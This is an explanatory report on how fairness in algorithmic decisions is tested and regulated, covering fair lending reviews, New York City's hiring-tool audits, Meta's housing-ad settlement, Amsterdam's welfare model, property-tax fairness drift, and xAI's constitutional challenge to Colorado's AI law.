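| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Examination of data for bias, and measures against it | National authorities | December 2, 2027 for most listed uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California employment rules | Employers and their agents | Not to discriminate; records for four years | Applicants, employees and the state | October 1, 2025 | Damages and court orders |
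| California privacy rules | Businesses above the thresholds | Notice, access, and an opt-out or human appeal | Affected people | January 1, 2027 | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional (2025 amounts) |
| Illinois | Employers | No discriminatory effect; notice of AI use | Applicants and employees | January 1, 2026 | Back pay, damages and legal fees |
| Texas | Developers and deployers | No intentional discrimination | The state, through its attorney general | January 1, 2026 | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, after 60 days to cure |

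## What firms do when they must test for discrimination

Most of the duties in the table above are new or have not taken effect, so their effects are unknown. Three older obligations offer some evidence. American lenders have worked under anti-discrimination law for about 50 years, Meta agreed in January 2023 to numerical limits on how unevenly it delivers housing ads, and New York City has enforced audits of hiring tools since July 2023. All three led firms to run statistical tests. The tests had more influence when an official with access to the firm's records checked them.

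### How lenders review a model

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbid discrimination in lending. *The Fair Lending Model*, by Emily Black, Miranda Bogen, Logan Koepke and three co-authors, examines how lenders comply with these laws. The researchers contacted more than 100 practitioners and interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators for up to an hour each. Nobody from a small lender or a state regulator took part, and participants may have described their own compliance work too favorably. The study reports what practitioners say they do and does not measure whether disparities shrank.

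Everyone who worked at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team with a formal procedure. The details differ from firm to firm, but the usual steps are:

1. The team ranks each model by risk. Models that approve loans or set their price get the closest review.
2. Reviewers examine every input variable.
3. They test the riskiest models for disparate impact.
4. If they find a disparity that the firm considers significant, they look for a less discriminatory algorithm.
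5. Business executives decide whether to adopt it, and the team documents the reasons for regulators.

In the second step, reviewers ask whether a variable is intuitively connected to loan repayment and whether it correlates strongly with race or another protected attribute. A former regulator described lenders that sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. Modelers may not use red variables, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear link to credit.

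The third step requires the applicants' race, which lenders generally lack outside mortgage lending. Most estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines surname and address. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, and the applicant's neighborhood is home to one in 10,000 white Americans and four in 10,000 Black Americans. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6/2.2 = 73%. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises many lenders, published a paper indicating that lenders could use this method. That made testing possible, but it also gave lenders a reason never to ask borrowers their race.

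With these estimates, a lender can calculate the ratio of approval rates, as under the four-fifths rule, and the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the averages are 700 and 670 and the standard deviation is 60, the difference is 0.5. One lawyer's firm used a weaker test that compared the model's predictions with each group's past default rates. If the model did not widen the historical gap, the firm considered it low-risk. That amounts to checking calibration against old records, so it cannot reveal bias in those records.

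Most interviewees said that their firms search for alternatives by removing one variable at a time and retraining. This takes little computation, but it can overlook variables that duplicate each other. Suppose a model uses an applicant's neighborhood and the branch where they applied, and both carry the same information about race. If either is removed, the retrained model relies on the other, so neither test shows much improvement, although removing both might. A model with 100 variables has 4,950 pairs of variables, and none are tested when variables are removed one at a time.

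A few firms go much further and build the thousands of candidate models mentioned earlier. One engineer's firm used adversarial networks, which train one model against another, and found them far more effective than dropping variables. By contrast, a lawyer said that their bank, which operates under the same statutes, often skipped statistical testing of ordinary models that use standard credit data because it was unsure what it would change.

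### The wall between modelers and group data

Many of the fairness methods in earlier sections use demographic data during training. Lenders usually keep such data away from the people who build their models, because their lawyers fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. The modelers form a "first line", and a separate compliance team, the "second line", holds the demographic estimates and runs the tests.

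The separation between teams often keeps engineers from seeing the test results as well as the data. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see the analysis it had failed, which led to rounds of guesswork between the two teams. Another said the separation was part of the reason they quit. Interviewees thought the arrangement had been workable when models were small and easy to rebuild, but found it a serious obstacle with modern ones.

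Some lenders are relaxing the separation between their modelers and data on race. At a few, the modelers finish their best model, record that they have done so, and only then test it for disparate impact. Another lender gives modelers a tool that estimates a model's disparity without showing anyone's race. It limits how often they can use the tool, because someone who tested 150 variations could work out which changes affect which group and recover much of the information that the separation was meant to protect.

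Black, Bogen, Koepke and their co-authors think that lawyers exaggerate the conflict between the two legal doctrines. Fear of that conflict still affects practice, because even a method that performs well in research cannot help borrowers if a lender's legal department rejects it.

### Executives decide, examiners ask

A fair lending team can recommend an alternative model but cannot impose it. Executives weigh the cost of the change against the legal risk of keeping the original, and they may accept that risk. One participant called the question of how much performance to give up "the source of half of my misery in life." Executives decide that too, usually case by case.

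Several firms accept almost no loss of performance in exchange for a fairer model. Some modelers measure performance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap, across all cut-offs, between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who score below the cut-off. According to one participant, some would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 because the original scored 0.50, a loss of 2%. The same participant noted that lenders let a model's performance decay by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. A firm that accepts a 5% decline in routine operation has trouble explaining why it rejects a fairer model over a 2% decline.

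Interviewees said their firms did this work mainly because they feared regulators. "They do it because they're afraid of regulation," one said. They worried more about examinations than lawsuits. Under Title VII, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission mostly waits for a worker to complain. Financial regulators can send examiners to a lender's offices whether or not they suspect discrimination. Examiners inspect the lender's procedures, order it to fix weaknesses, and can start enforcement proceedings if it doesn't.

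Examinations have more influence because a rejected borrower sees only one decision, while an examiner can ask for the approval rates, the list of alternatives and the firm's reason for turning each one down. Examinations also happen regularly, so a lender cannot count on nobody noticing. One lawyer said their firm documented its search for alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination.

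Examinations also limit what firms do. Credit law protects several characteristics, but firms mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Regulators set no performance tolerance, though some interviewees wanted one. Without one, some lenders could experiment, while others could concentrate on paperwork that would satisfy an examiner, such as a memo justifying a disparity they had made little effort to reduce.

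The researchers infer that lending law created a minimum level of practice that other industries lack. They base this on the contrast with earlier studies of unregulated firms and on comments such as one participant's remark that insurers do not test unless someone makes them. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, and outsiders cannot check it against the firms' results because examinations are confidential. The system also depends on the officials who run it. Even before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit rule, it announced in a memo that it would stop bias examinations based solely on statistics.

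### What New York asks for

New York City relies on publication instead of examiners. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 5, 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

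The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combination of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio, the figure used in the four-fifths rule.

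The median is a poor cutoff for testing a tool that picks only the best candidates. *Local Law 144* (2023), a study of the law's proposed metrics, argues that these metrics miss differences in scores away from the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

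The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure, although it may risk a lawsuit under other statutes.

### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

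The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. City rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders cannot see why. If no audit can be found, the employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may have hidden the report on an obscure page, or may be breaking the law. The study calls this "null compliance" because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

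Lawyers helped employers stay outside the scope of New York City's law on AI hiring tools. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found only five companies that had published audit results, and cites lawyers whose clients dropped their audits after the final rule narrowed the definition of the tools covered. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. That may have protected some applicants from a biased tool, but it returned them to human recruiters, whose decisions the law does not require anyone to audit.

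Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. One violation that lasts a year costs at most 365 × $1,500 = $547,500, while a published audit with a low ratio could give a plaintiff evidence for a much more expensive discrimination case. An interviewee in the lending study similarly said that voluntary testing can create legal risk for a firm.

### What the published audits contain

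For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The team found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and concluded that only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

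Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The 2024 study had found nearly all ratios above 0.8, but it counted individual ratios in a smaller set of reports. An audit can contain many ratios, so most ratios can be above 0.8 even when many audits include one below it.

Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the tool had evaluated some applicants whose race or sex the auditor did not know, and the calculations left those people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far they could change the result. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants have unknown membership, the group's true selection rate lies between

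s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and 40 more applicants did not state their sex. The ratio without those 40 is 0.9. If all 40 are women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate falls to 45/140 = 32% and the ratio to 0.64. If all 40 are women whom it selected, the rate rises to 85/140 = 61% and the ratio to 1.21. By this method, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

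Other faults had nothing to do with missing data:

- The law lets auditors combine data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.
- About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of real applicants. In some of these, the auditor generated the candidates' scores with a random number function, which cannot reveal anything about the tool.
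- Just over half of the audits reported a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the law requires.
- One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" various standards. The team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### What reviewers found at the city agency

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits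 and found at least 17 potential violations.

Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It refused to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

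That refusal leaves the main weakness in place. An applicant who never receives a notice does not know that a tool scored them and so has no reason to complain.

According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools, although most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. If DCWP uses its analysts to look for employers that failed to publish a required audit, Local Law 144 would start to resemble the lending system.

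### A numerical target for Meta

Neither lending regulators nor New York City tells a firm how small a disparity must be. Meta, however, agreed on numerical targets with the US Department of Justice in January 2023, after settling a case in June 2022 in which the department accused it of discriminating in the delivery of housing ads. An advertiser chooses which users are eligible to see an ad, but Meta's system picks which of them actually see it, so an ad that is open to everyone can reach mostly one group.

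Meta built a Variance Reduction System to correct this. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how the system compares the people who have seen an ad with those who were eligible to see it, then adjusts the ad's bids in later auctions to make the two groups more alike. If half of the eligible users are women but women receive only 35% of the impressions (the times the ad appears on a screen), the variance for sex is 15%.

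The settlement set targets in stages. By the end of 2023, Meta had to bring the variance for sex to 10% or less on 91.7% of covered housing ads, and the variance for estimated race or ethnicity to 10% or less on 81.0%. Meta had to file a compliance report every four months, and the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the Justice Department approved, checked the reports. The settlement ran until June 27, 2026.

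*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system from outside with real ads. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The paper attributes part of the problem to three terms of the settlement.

First, the targets count impressions, not people. Suppose 500 men each see an ad once and 100 women each see it five times. Both groups receive 500 impressions, so the variance is zero, although the ad reached five times as many men.

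The settlement also permits levelling down. If an ad that used to reach 600 men and 400 women for $100 now reaches 400 of each for the same price, the disparity is gone, but only because 200 fewer men see the ad. The cost per person rises from 10 cents to 12.5 cents. Meta may also apply the system to small advertisers only.

The researchers then tried their own method, which reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less. The higher cost therefore came from how Meta met its target, and a better target might have prevented it. Still, unlike New York's law, the settlement made the company change how its system works and gave an outsider the job of checking the numbers.

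### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam set out to build a fair system, whereas a firm may do little more than its regulator demands. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to score welfare applications and flag the ones that caseworkers should investigate for errors or fraud. In 2025, journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project's history after the city gave them unusual access to its work.

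The team followed much of researchers' advice. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 characteristics, and left out nationality, gender, age and obvious stand-ins such as postal codes. It consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and tested it for bias before using it.

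The first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The team reweighted the training data, a method related to those described earlier, and the gap largely closed. In 2023 the city piloted the model on real applications, and this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. The model also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation. The city ended the project and left the decisions to its caseworkers.

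Selection bias is one possible explanation. The training records covered only people whom officials had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered everyone who applied, so weights that balanced the first population may not have balanced the second. Chance may also have contributed, because few people in any one group are wrongly flagged in a small pilot. In either case, a test on old records could not have shown whether the model would be fair to new applicants.

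Amsterdam discovered the problem because it kept measuring after the model had passed its tests, and it was willing to abandon several years of work. A vendor with customers waiting would find that harder. The case also weakens the idea that a developer can meet its duty by following a list of recommended steps, since the city had completed most of them before the pilot began.

### Parts that pass alone

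Amsterdam controlled its whole system, but an employer often buys a résumé parser from one company, a ranking model from another and a platform to run them from a third. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that such parts can each seem fair and still discriminate when combined.

Suppose a parser misreads one field on a quarter of the résumés in each of two groups, so it passes a test for equal accuracy. But the errors affect the address for group a and the employment dates for group b, perhaps because the groups tend to format their résumés differently. The ranking model ignores addresses, rejects anyone without dates and advances half of the rest.

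| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Résumés with an error | 250 (address) | 250 (employment dates) |
| Résumés with usable dates | 1,000 | 750 |
| Applicants advanced | 500 | 375 |

The ranking model also passes on its own, because it advances the same share of both groups when given correct data. The two parts together produce an impact ratio of 375/500 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

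Small gaps can also compound. If three successive tools each have a ratio of 0.9 for the same group, every vendor can truthfully report that its product passes, but the final ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed the academic literature and three laws, but did not test a working system. They point out that Local Law 144 puts every duty on the employer, who usually cannot inspect the software. Vendors can refuse to help an auditor by citing trade secrets, and they rarely see how their products perform at a particular employer. The law also does not specify whether the "tool" that an auditor must test is the parser, the ranking model or the whole chain. Lending has a similar gap, because fair lending law covers the lender but not the company that sells it credit scores.

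They go further and claim that even if everyone cooperated, no single party could see enough to audit the combined system. That seems too strong. An employer knows who applied and who advanced, so with demographic data it can calculate the ratio for the whole chain without inspecting any of the parts. But it cannot find the cause alone. In the example, the employer would see the ratio of 0.75 but would need the parser's output to learn that missing dates were responsible. Colorado's new documentation duties may help, since developers must tell deployers about known limitations, but neither vendor in the example would know of a limitation to report.

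Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend auditing the complete system as each employer uses it and monitoring it continuously. A vendor's certificate would then be evidence about only one part of the system, and the employer would still have to measure the result.

### Fairness that changes after deployment

A system can also pass a fairness test as a whole and become unfair later, with no change to its code. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied this in property tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county estimates each home's value and bases the owner's tax on it. For years it had overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid too much.

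A new assessor replaced the old formulas with a machine learning model and better geographic data. The county reassesses a third of its territory each year, so the new system reached three areas in different years. Liu measured unfairness as the slope of the relationship between a home's value and its assessment as a share of its price. A slope of −0.43 means that this share is 0.43% lower for a home worth 1% more than another, and a slope of zero would be fair.

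| | Chicago (2021) | Northern suburbs (2022) | Southern suburbs (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope under the old values | −0.43 | About half as steep | −0.46 in 2017, −0.38 before the next reassessment |
| Change after the new model | +0.216 | No meaningful change | −0.01 |
| Average error before the new model | 40.0% | 17.1% | 26.7% |
| Average error after the new model | 28.0% | 15.9% | About the same |

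In Chicago, the model removed about half of the unfairness. Liu estimates that the assessment of a $200,000 home fell by about $39,000 relative to that of a $543,000 home, which would save the cheaper home's owner about $660 a year. The effect is uncertain because its statistical significance depends on the specification (p = 0.03 in one and 0.08 in another).

The northern suburbs had less unfairness to remove, and in the southern suburbs, rising home prices had already removed some. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The county's values stayed fixed between reassessments, so the overvaluation of cheap homes shrank. For example, if the county values a $100,000 home at $130,000 and the home's price then rises to $130,000, the assessment becomes accurate. A reassessment in 2020, before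 the new model, improved the slope by only another 0.02.

In 2023, prices stalled in the neighborhoods where they had risen fastest, just as the new model set its values based on the preceding boom. Those values were therefore too high from the first day. In Chicago, where prices in such neighborhoods kept rising, the same model set values too low.

An auditor would have praised the model after examining only Chicago but called it useless after examining only the southern suburbs. Liu objects that current laws schedule audits by the calendar or by changes to the software. New York requires an audit every year. The European Union requires a new conformity assessment only when someone substantially modifies the system, and its monitoring rules do not specify what should trigger a review. Liu proposes starting a review when the cheap and expensive segments of the market begin to diverge.

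The proposal suits systems that estimate a price, such as home valuations and insurance premiums, because anyone can watch the prices. Liu expects similar drift in credit scoring, but the evidence comes from one county's property taxes. A hiring tool has no market price to watch, so an employer would instead have to track who applies and who advances each month, and reopen the audit when either changes.

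## Constitutional and political objections in the United States

Lenders' reviews, New York's audits and Meta's targets are all based on the idea that someone should measure gaps between groups. Some opponents argue that a legal duty to prevent such gaps is itself unlawful, because it pushes firms to sort people by race and lets the state decide what an AI model tells its users. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made these arguments in court in April 2026, and President Trump's administration joined the case.

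### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the state's 2024 law and its duty of care were due to start. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains six claims: two about free speech, two about interstate commerce, one about vague wording and one about equal protection. The company develops Grok, a general-purpose language model. It accepted that the law would cover Grok, because customers can use the model to screen résumés or help process mortgages.

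On April 24 the Justice Department intervened against a state AI law for the first time, joining xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department used a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the federal government join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. The government's complaint argues equal protection and does not mention the law's effects on other states, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026).

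Colorado has never answered xAI in court. *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (Mekelburg, 2026) reported that the state attorney general's office declined to comment on the intervention. The parties soon agreed to pause the case. Weiser was also in an awkward position to defend the law, having called it "really problematic" in August 2025. The replies to xAI therefore come mostly from the text of the law, earlier court decisions, legal scholars and civil rights groups.

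Two of xAI's complaints are easier to answer than the others. The first is that the law applied to decisions about any Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, although xAI has no office in the state. But in National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. The second complaint is that the law is too vague. This is a weak objection to "reasonable care", a term from negligence law. But xAI fairly asks whether one customer's complaint would count as a "credible report" of discrimination under the reporting duty, which official rules could have settled.

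### The free speech argument

xAI's main argument runs as follows:

1. A developer expresses its values when it picks training data, decides which answers to reward and writes the model's standing instructions. Grok's instructions, for example, allow politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated.
2. The Supreme Court protects comparable choices by the makers of video games and, since Moody v. NetChoice in 2024, by social media companies that select and arrange posts.
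3. A duty to prevent disparities would force a developer to change its choices. It might have to add "she worked as an engineer" to training data that contain "he worked as an engineer".
4. The duty depends on content, because it applies to a model's output about jobs and loans but not about protein folding. It also depends on viewpoint, because the law exempted some efforts to increase diversity.
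5. Such a law must survive strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that it chose the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest. Existing laws against intentional discrimination would be less restrictive.

xAI adds that users have their own right to receive Grok's answers, even if a machine has no right to speak. It cites a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, although the foreign authors had no rights under the US Constitution.

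A law against discriminatory hiring, however, regulates a decision, even when the employer puts it in words. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), the Supreme Court gave the example of a sign reading "White Applicants Only", which Congress can make an employer take down because the ban on discrimination in hiring regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. In 1973 the Court let Pittsburgh stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women. By the same reasoning, a model's "reject" on a job application is part of the hiring decision. Colorado's duty applied only to systems that made such decisions or were a substantial factor in them.

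Moody also gives xAI less support than the company claims. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the First Amendment might apply differently to a company that lets an AI tool make its choices. She questioned whether a human with speech rights would still be making the expressive choice.

This reply works better for a credit score than for a general chatbot. The law covered "any content" about a person that someone used as a basis for a decision. xAI gives the example of judges who ask an AI system for a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants with their schools and grades. Changes to a general model can also affect conversations unrelated to hiring. Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that training a model to avoid bias could make its answers less accurate where the law or the facts differ between groups.

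But xAI overstates how much the law would have forced it to change. It asserts in its complaint that every way of meeting the duty involves altering the training data, the model's internal workings or its fine-tuning, yet it mentions research in the same paragraph that changes only the instructions. A developer could also have tested the model, warned customers about a gap or forbidden a risky use. The duty covered only risks from uses the developer intended and contracted for. xAI's consumer terms already prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about credit and employment, but its business terms do not expressly do so. xAI could have reduced its exposure by extending that ban to businesses, though it would have lost some business customers.

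In its other free speech claim, xAI argues that the state compelled it to speak by requiring statements about how it finds and reduces discrimination. Since Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), courts have generally let states require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. Error rates for each group fit that description, but a statement about "algorithmic discrimination" fits less clearly if the firm disputes the state's definition of the term. xAI has had little success with this argument so far. Cooper and colleagues report that a federal court refused to suspend a California law on disclosing training data while xAI challenged it, and that the company appealed.

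### Does preventing disparities require discrimination?

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts apply strict scrutiny to almost any government use of race. The Justice Department (2026) argues that Colorado's law compelled discrimination by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities, and authorized it by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

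The argument about compulsion is that a firm that can be liable for a gap it did not intend will monitor its results by race and, when it finds a gap, adjust its system until the gap disappears, because that is the surest way to remove the legal risk. According to the government's complaint, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar argument in the 2009 firefighters' case, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, writing that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" and that the Court would one day have to reconcile it with equal protection.

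An employer's model might select 40% of applicants from one racial group and 24% from another. If the employer closes the gap by lowering the cut-off for the second group, it treats each applicant according to race, as the government fears. But it could instead drop a variable that does not predict performance, switch to an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, or keep the model and prove that the gap reflects real differences in qualifications. None of these alternatives depends on an applicant's race. Colorado's law did not require equal selection rates, and its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only differences that were already unlawful.

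The government's argument is therefore hard to confine to Colorado. If liability for unintended disparities compels discrimination, so do the disparate impact provisions that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. The Supreme Court has not accepted that conclusion. In Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities (2015), it held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Both sides can quote the decision, because the Court also warned that liability for a statistical gap alone could lead to quotas and raise serious constitutional questions. It responded to that danger by limiting the doctrine rather than abolishing it, and required plaintiffs to identify the policy that causes the gap.

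Legal scholars disagree about how much of disparate-impact doctrine Ricci threatens. In *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010), the law professor Richard Primus sets out several readings. Under the broadest, any attempt to correct a racial disparity is a racial decision, so the whole doctrine is suspect. Under a narrower one, similar to Black and colleagues' reading, New Haven went wrong because its decision harmed identifiable firefighters. The narrower reading would allow a developer to pick a fairer model before anyone has applied, but the broadest would leave that choice open to challenge.

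Lenders' behavior is evidence against the prediction that firms will turn to racial balancing. Under decades of disparate impact rules, many lenders kept racial data away from their modelers, and some rejected fairer models because they performed slightly worse. The government has better evidence from language models. Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit favored Black candidates, and xAI warns that developers may overcorrect in this way. Nobody has shown that legal pressure caused these racial gaps. Colorado's law would also have applied to them, because scoring white applicants lower for their race treats them differently on a protected ground.

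#### The diversity exemption

The government's other claim concerns the exemption for AI systems whose sole purpose is to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI argues that the exemption gave developers a choice between full liability and building a model that promotes diversity.

That reading is too broad. The exemption covered using AI for the sole purpose of widening a pool, as when a university looks for possible applicants in places where few people apply. It did not mention choosing from the pool. A general chatbot has many purposes, and a résumé screener is used to choose among applicants. An employer that used the exemption to select people by race would still have violated Title VII.

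The exemption's wording was still vulnerable. The law did not define "diversity" or "historical discrimination", and a program that recruits only people of one race is a racial classification, which the Supreme Court does not allow merely to remedy society's past discrimination. But a court that agreed with this objection could have struck out the exemption and kept the duty of care, so the objection is a weak reason to throw out the whole law.

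Governor Jared Polis gave the challengers a more basic argument when he signed the law, writing that anti-discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. Civil rights groups such as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund reply that intent is hard to prove and that neutral rules can preserve the effects of past discrimination, as Duke Power's diploma requirement did. Polis's description also leaves out the Griggs decision, which had allowed claims without intent since 1971. A law limited to intent would miss most of the cases in this field. The health care algorithm, for example, harmed Black patients even though its developer did not set out to disadvantage them.

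### The case after the repeal

On April 27, 2026, a magistrate judge paused the case at the request of all three parties. His order says nothing about who was right. It works as follows:

1. Colorado may not penalize or investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.
2. xAI has to file that request, and a revised complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules.
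3. All other deadlines wait for the ruling.

The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act during the same legislative session, including the one Polis signed in May. If Colorado had adopted its rules on December 31, 2026, xAI could have waited until January 28, 2027, to file. The new duties would then have been in force for four weeks, and the attorney general could not have opened an investigation until two weeks after a later ruling. The order's wording does not limit this protection to one company, although Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes the protection as covering alleged violations generally.

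By November 16, 2026, xAI had not filed its request, and the court had not ruled on the constitutional claims. The National Law Review considers many of the claims moot because the replacement law contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The equal protection claim was aimed mainly at that duty. The claim about compelled documents could survive in a new form, because developers must still describe their systems' uses, data and known limitations.

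The suit probably sped up the repeal rather than causing it. On March 17, three weeks before xAI sued, a working group that Polis convened published a draft without the duty of care. LexBlog attributes the content of the change mainly to business pressure and the working group, and the speed of the final weeks partly to the suit and the federal government.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

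A year earlier, on April 23, 2025, Trump had signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. Its rationale resembles the later argument against Colorado, that firms will balance their results by race to avoid liability. The order directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and review those already under way, and directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact.

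A president cannot repeal a statute, so the order works by withdrawing enforcement and regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close, by the end of September 2025, complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department deleted the doctrine from its regulations under Title VI, which forbids discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. The deleted provisions had applied to police departments and courts with Justice Department grants, including some that use tools like COMPAS. Only federal officials could enforce those provisions, because a 2001 Supreme Court decision had barred private individuals from suing under them.

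The largest change for developers of credit models came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. On April 22, 2026, it published a new version of Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the change took effect on July 21. The regulation had recognized an "effects test" since the 1970s, but the new version states that the act does not authorize disparate impact claims.

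The Bureau's reasoning starts from the statute's words. The credit act forbids a creditor to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other attributes, but it has no phrase like those in Title VII, which also forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, or the Fair Housing Act, which forbids making housing "otherwise unavailable". The Supreme Court relied on phrases of this kind when it allowed disparate impact claims under the age discrimination and housing laws.

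Opponents, including the National Fair Housing Alliance and the National Consumer Law Center, base their reading of the statute on its history. When Congress expanded the act in 1976, committee reports endorsed the effects test from Griggs. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the rule at the time, adopted that approach the following year. Congress later amended the act several times without objecting. Opponents argue that Congress therefore knew how officials understood the word "discriminate" and accepted it.

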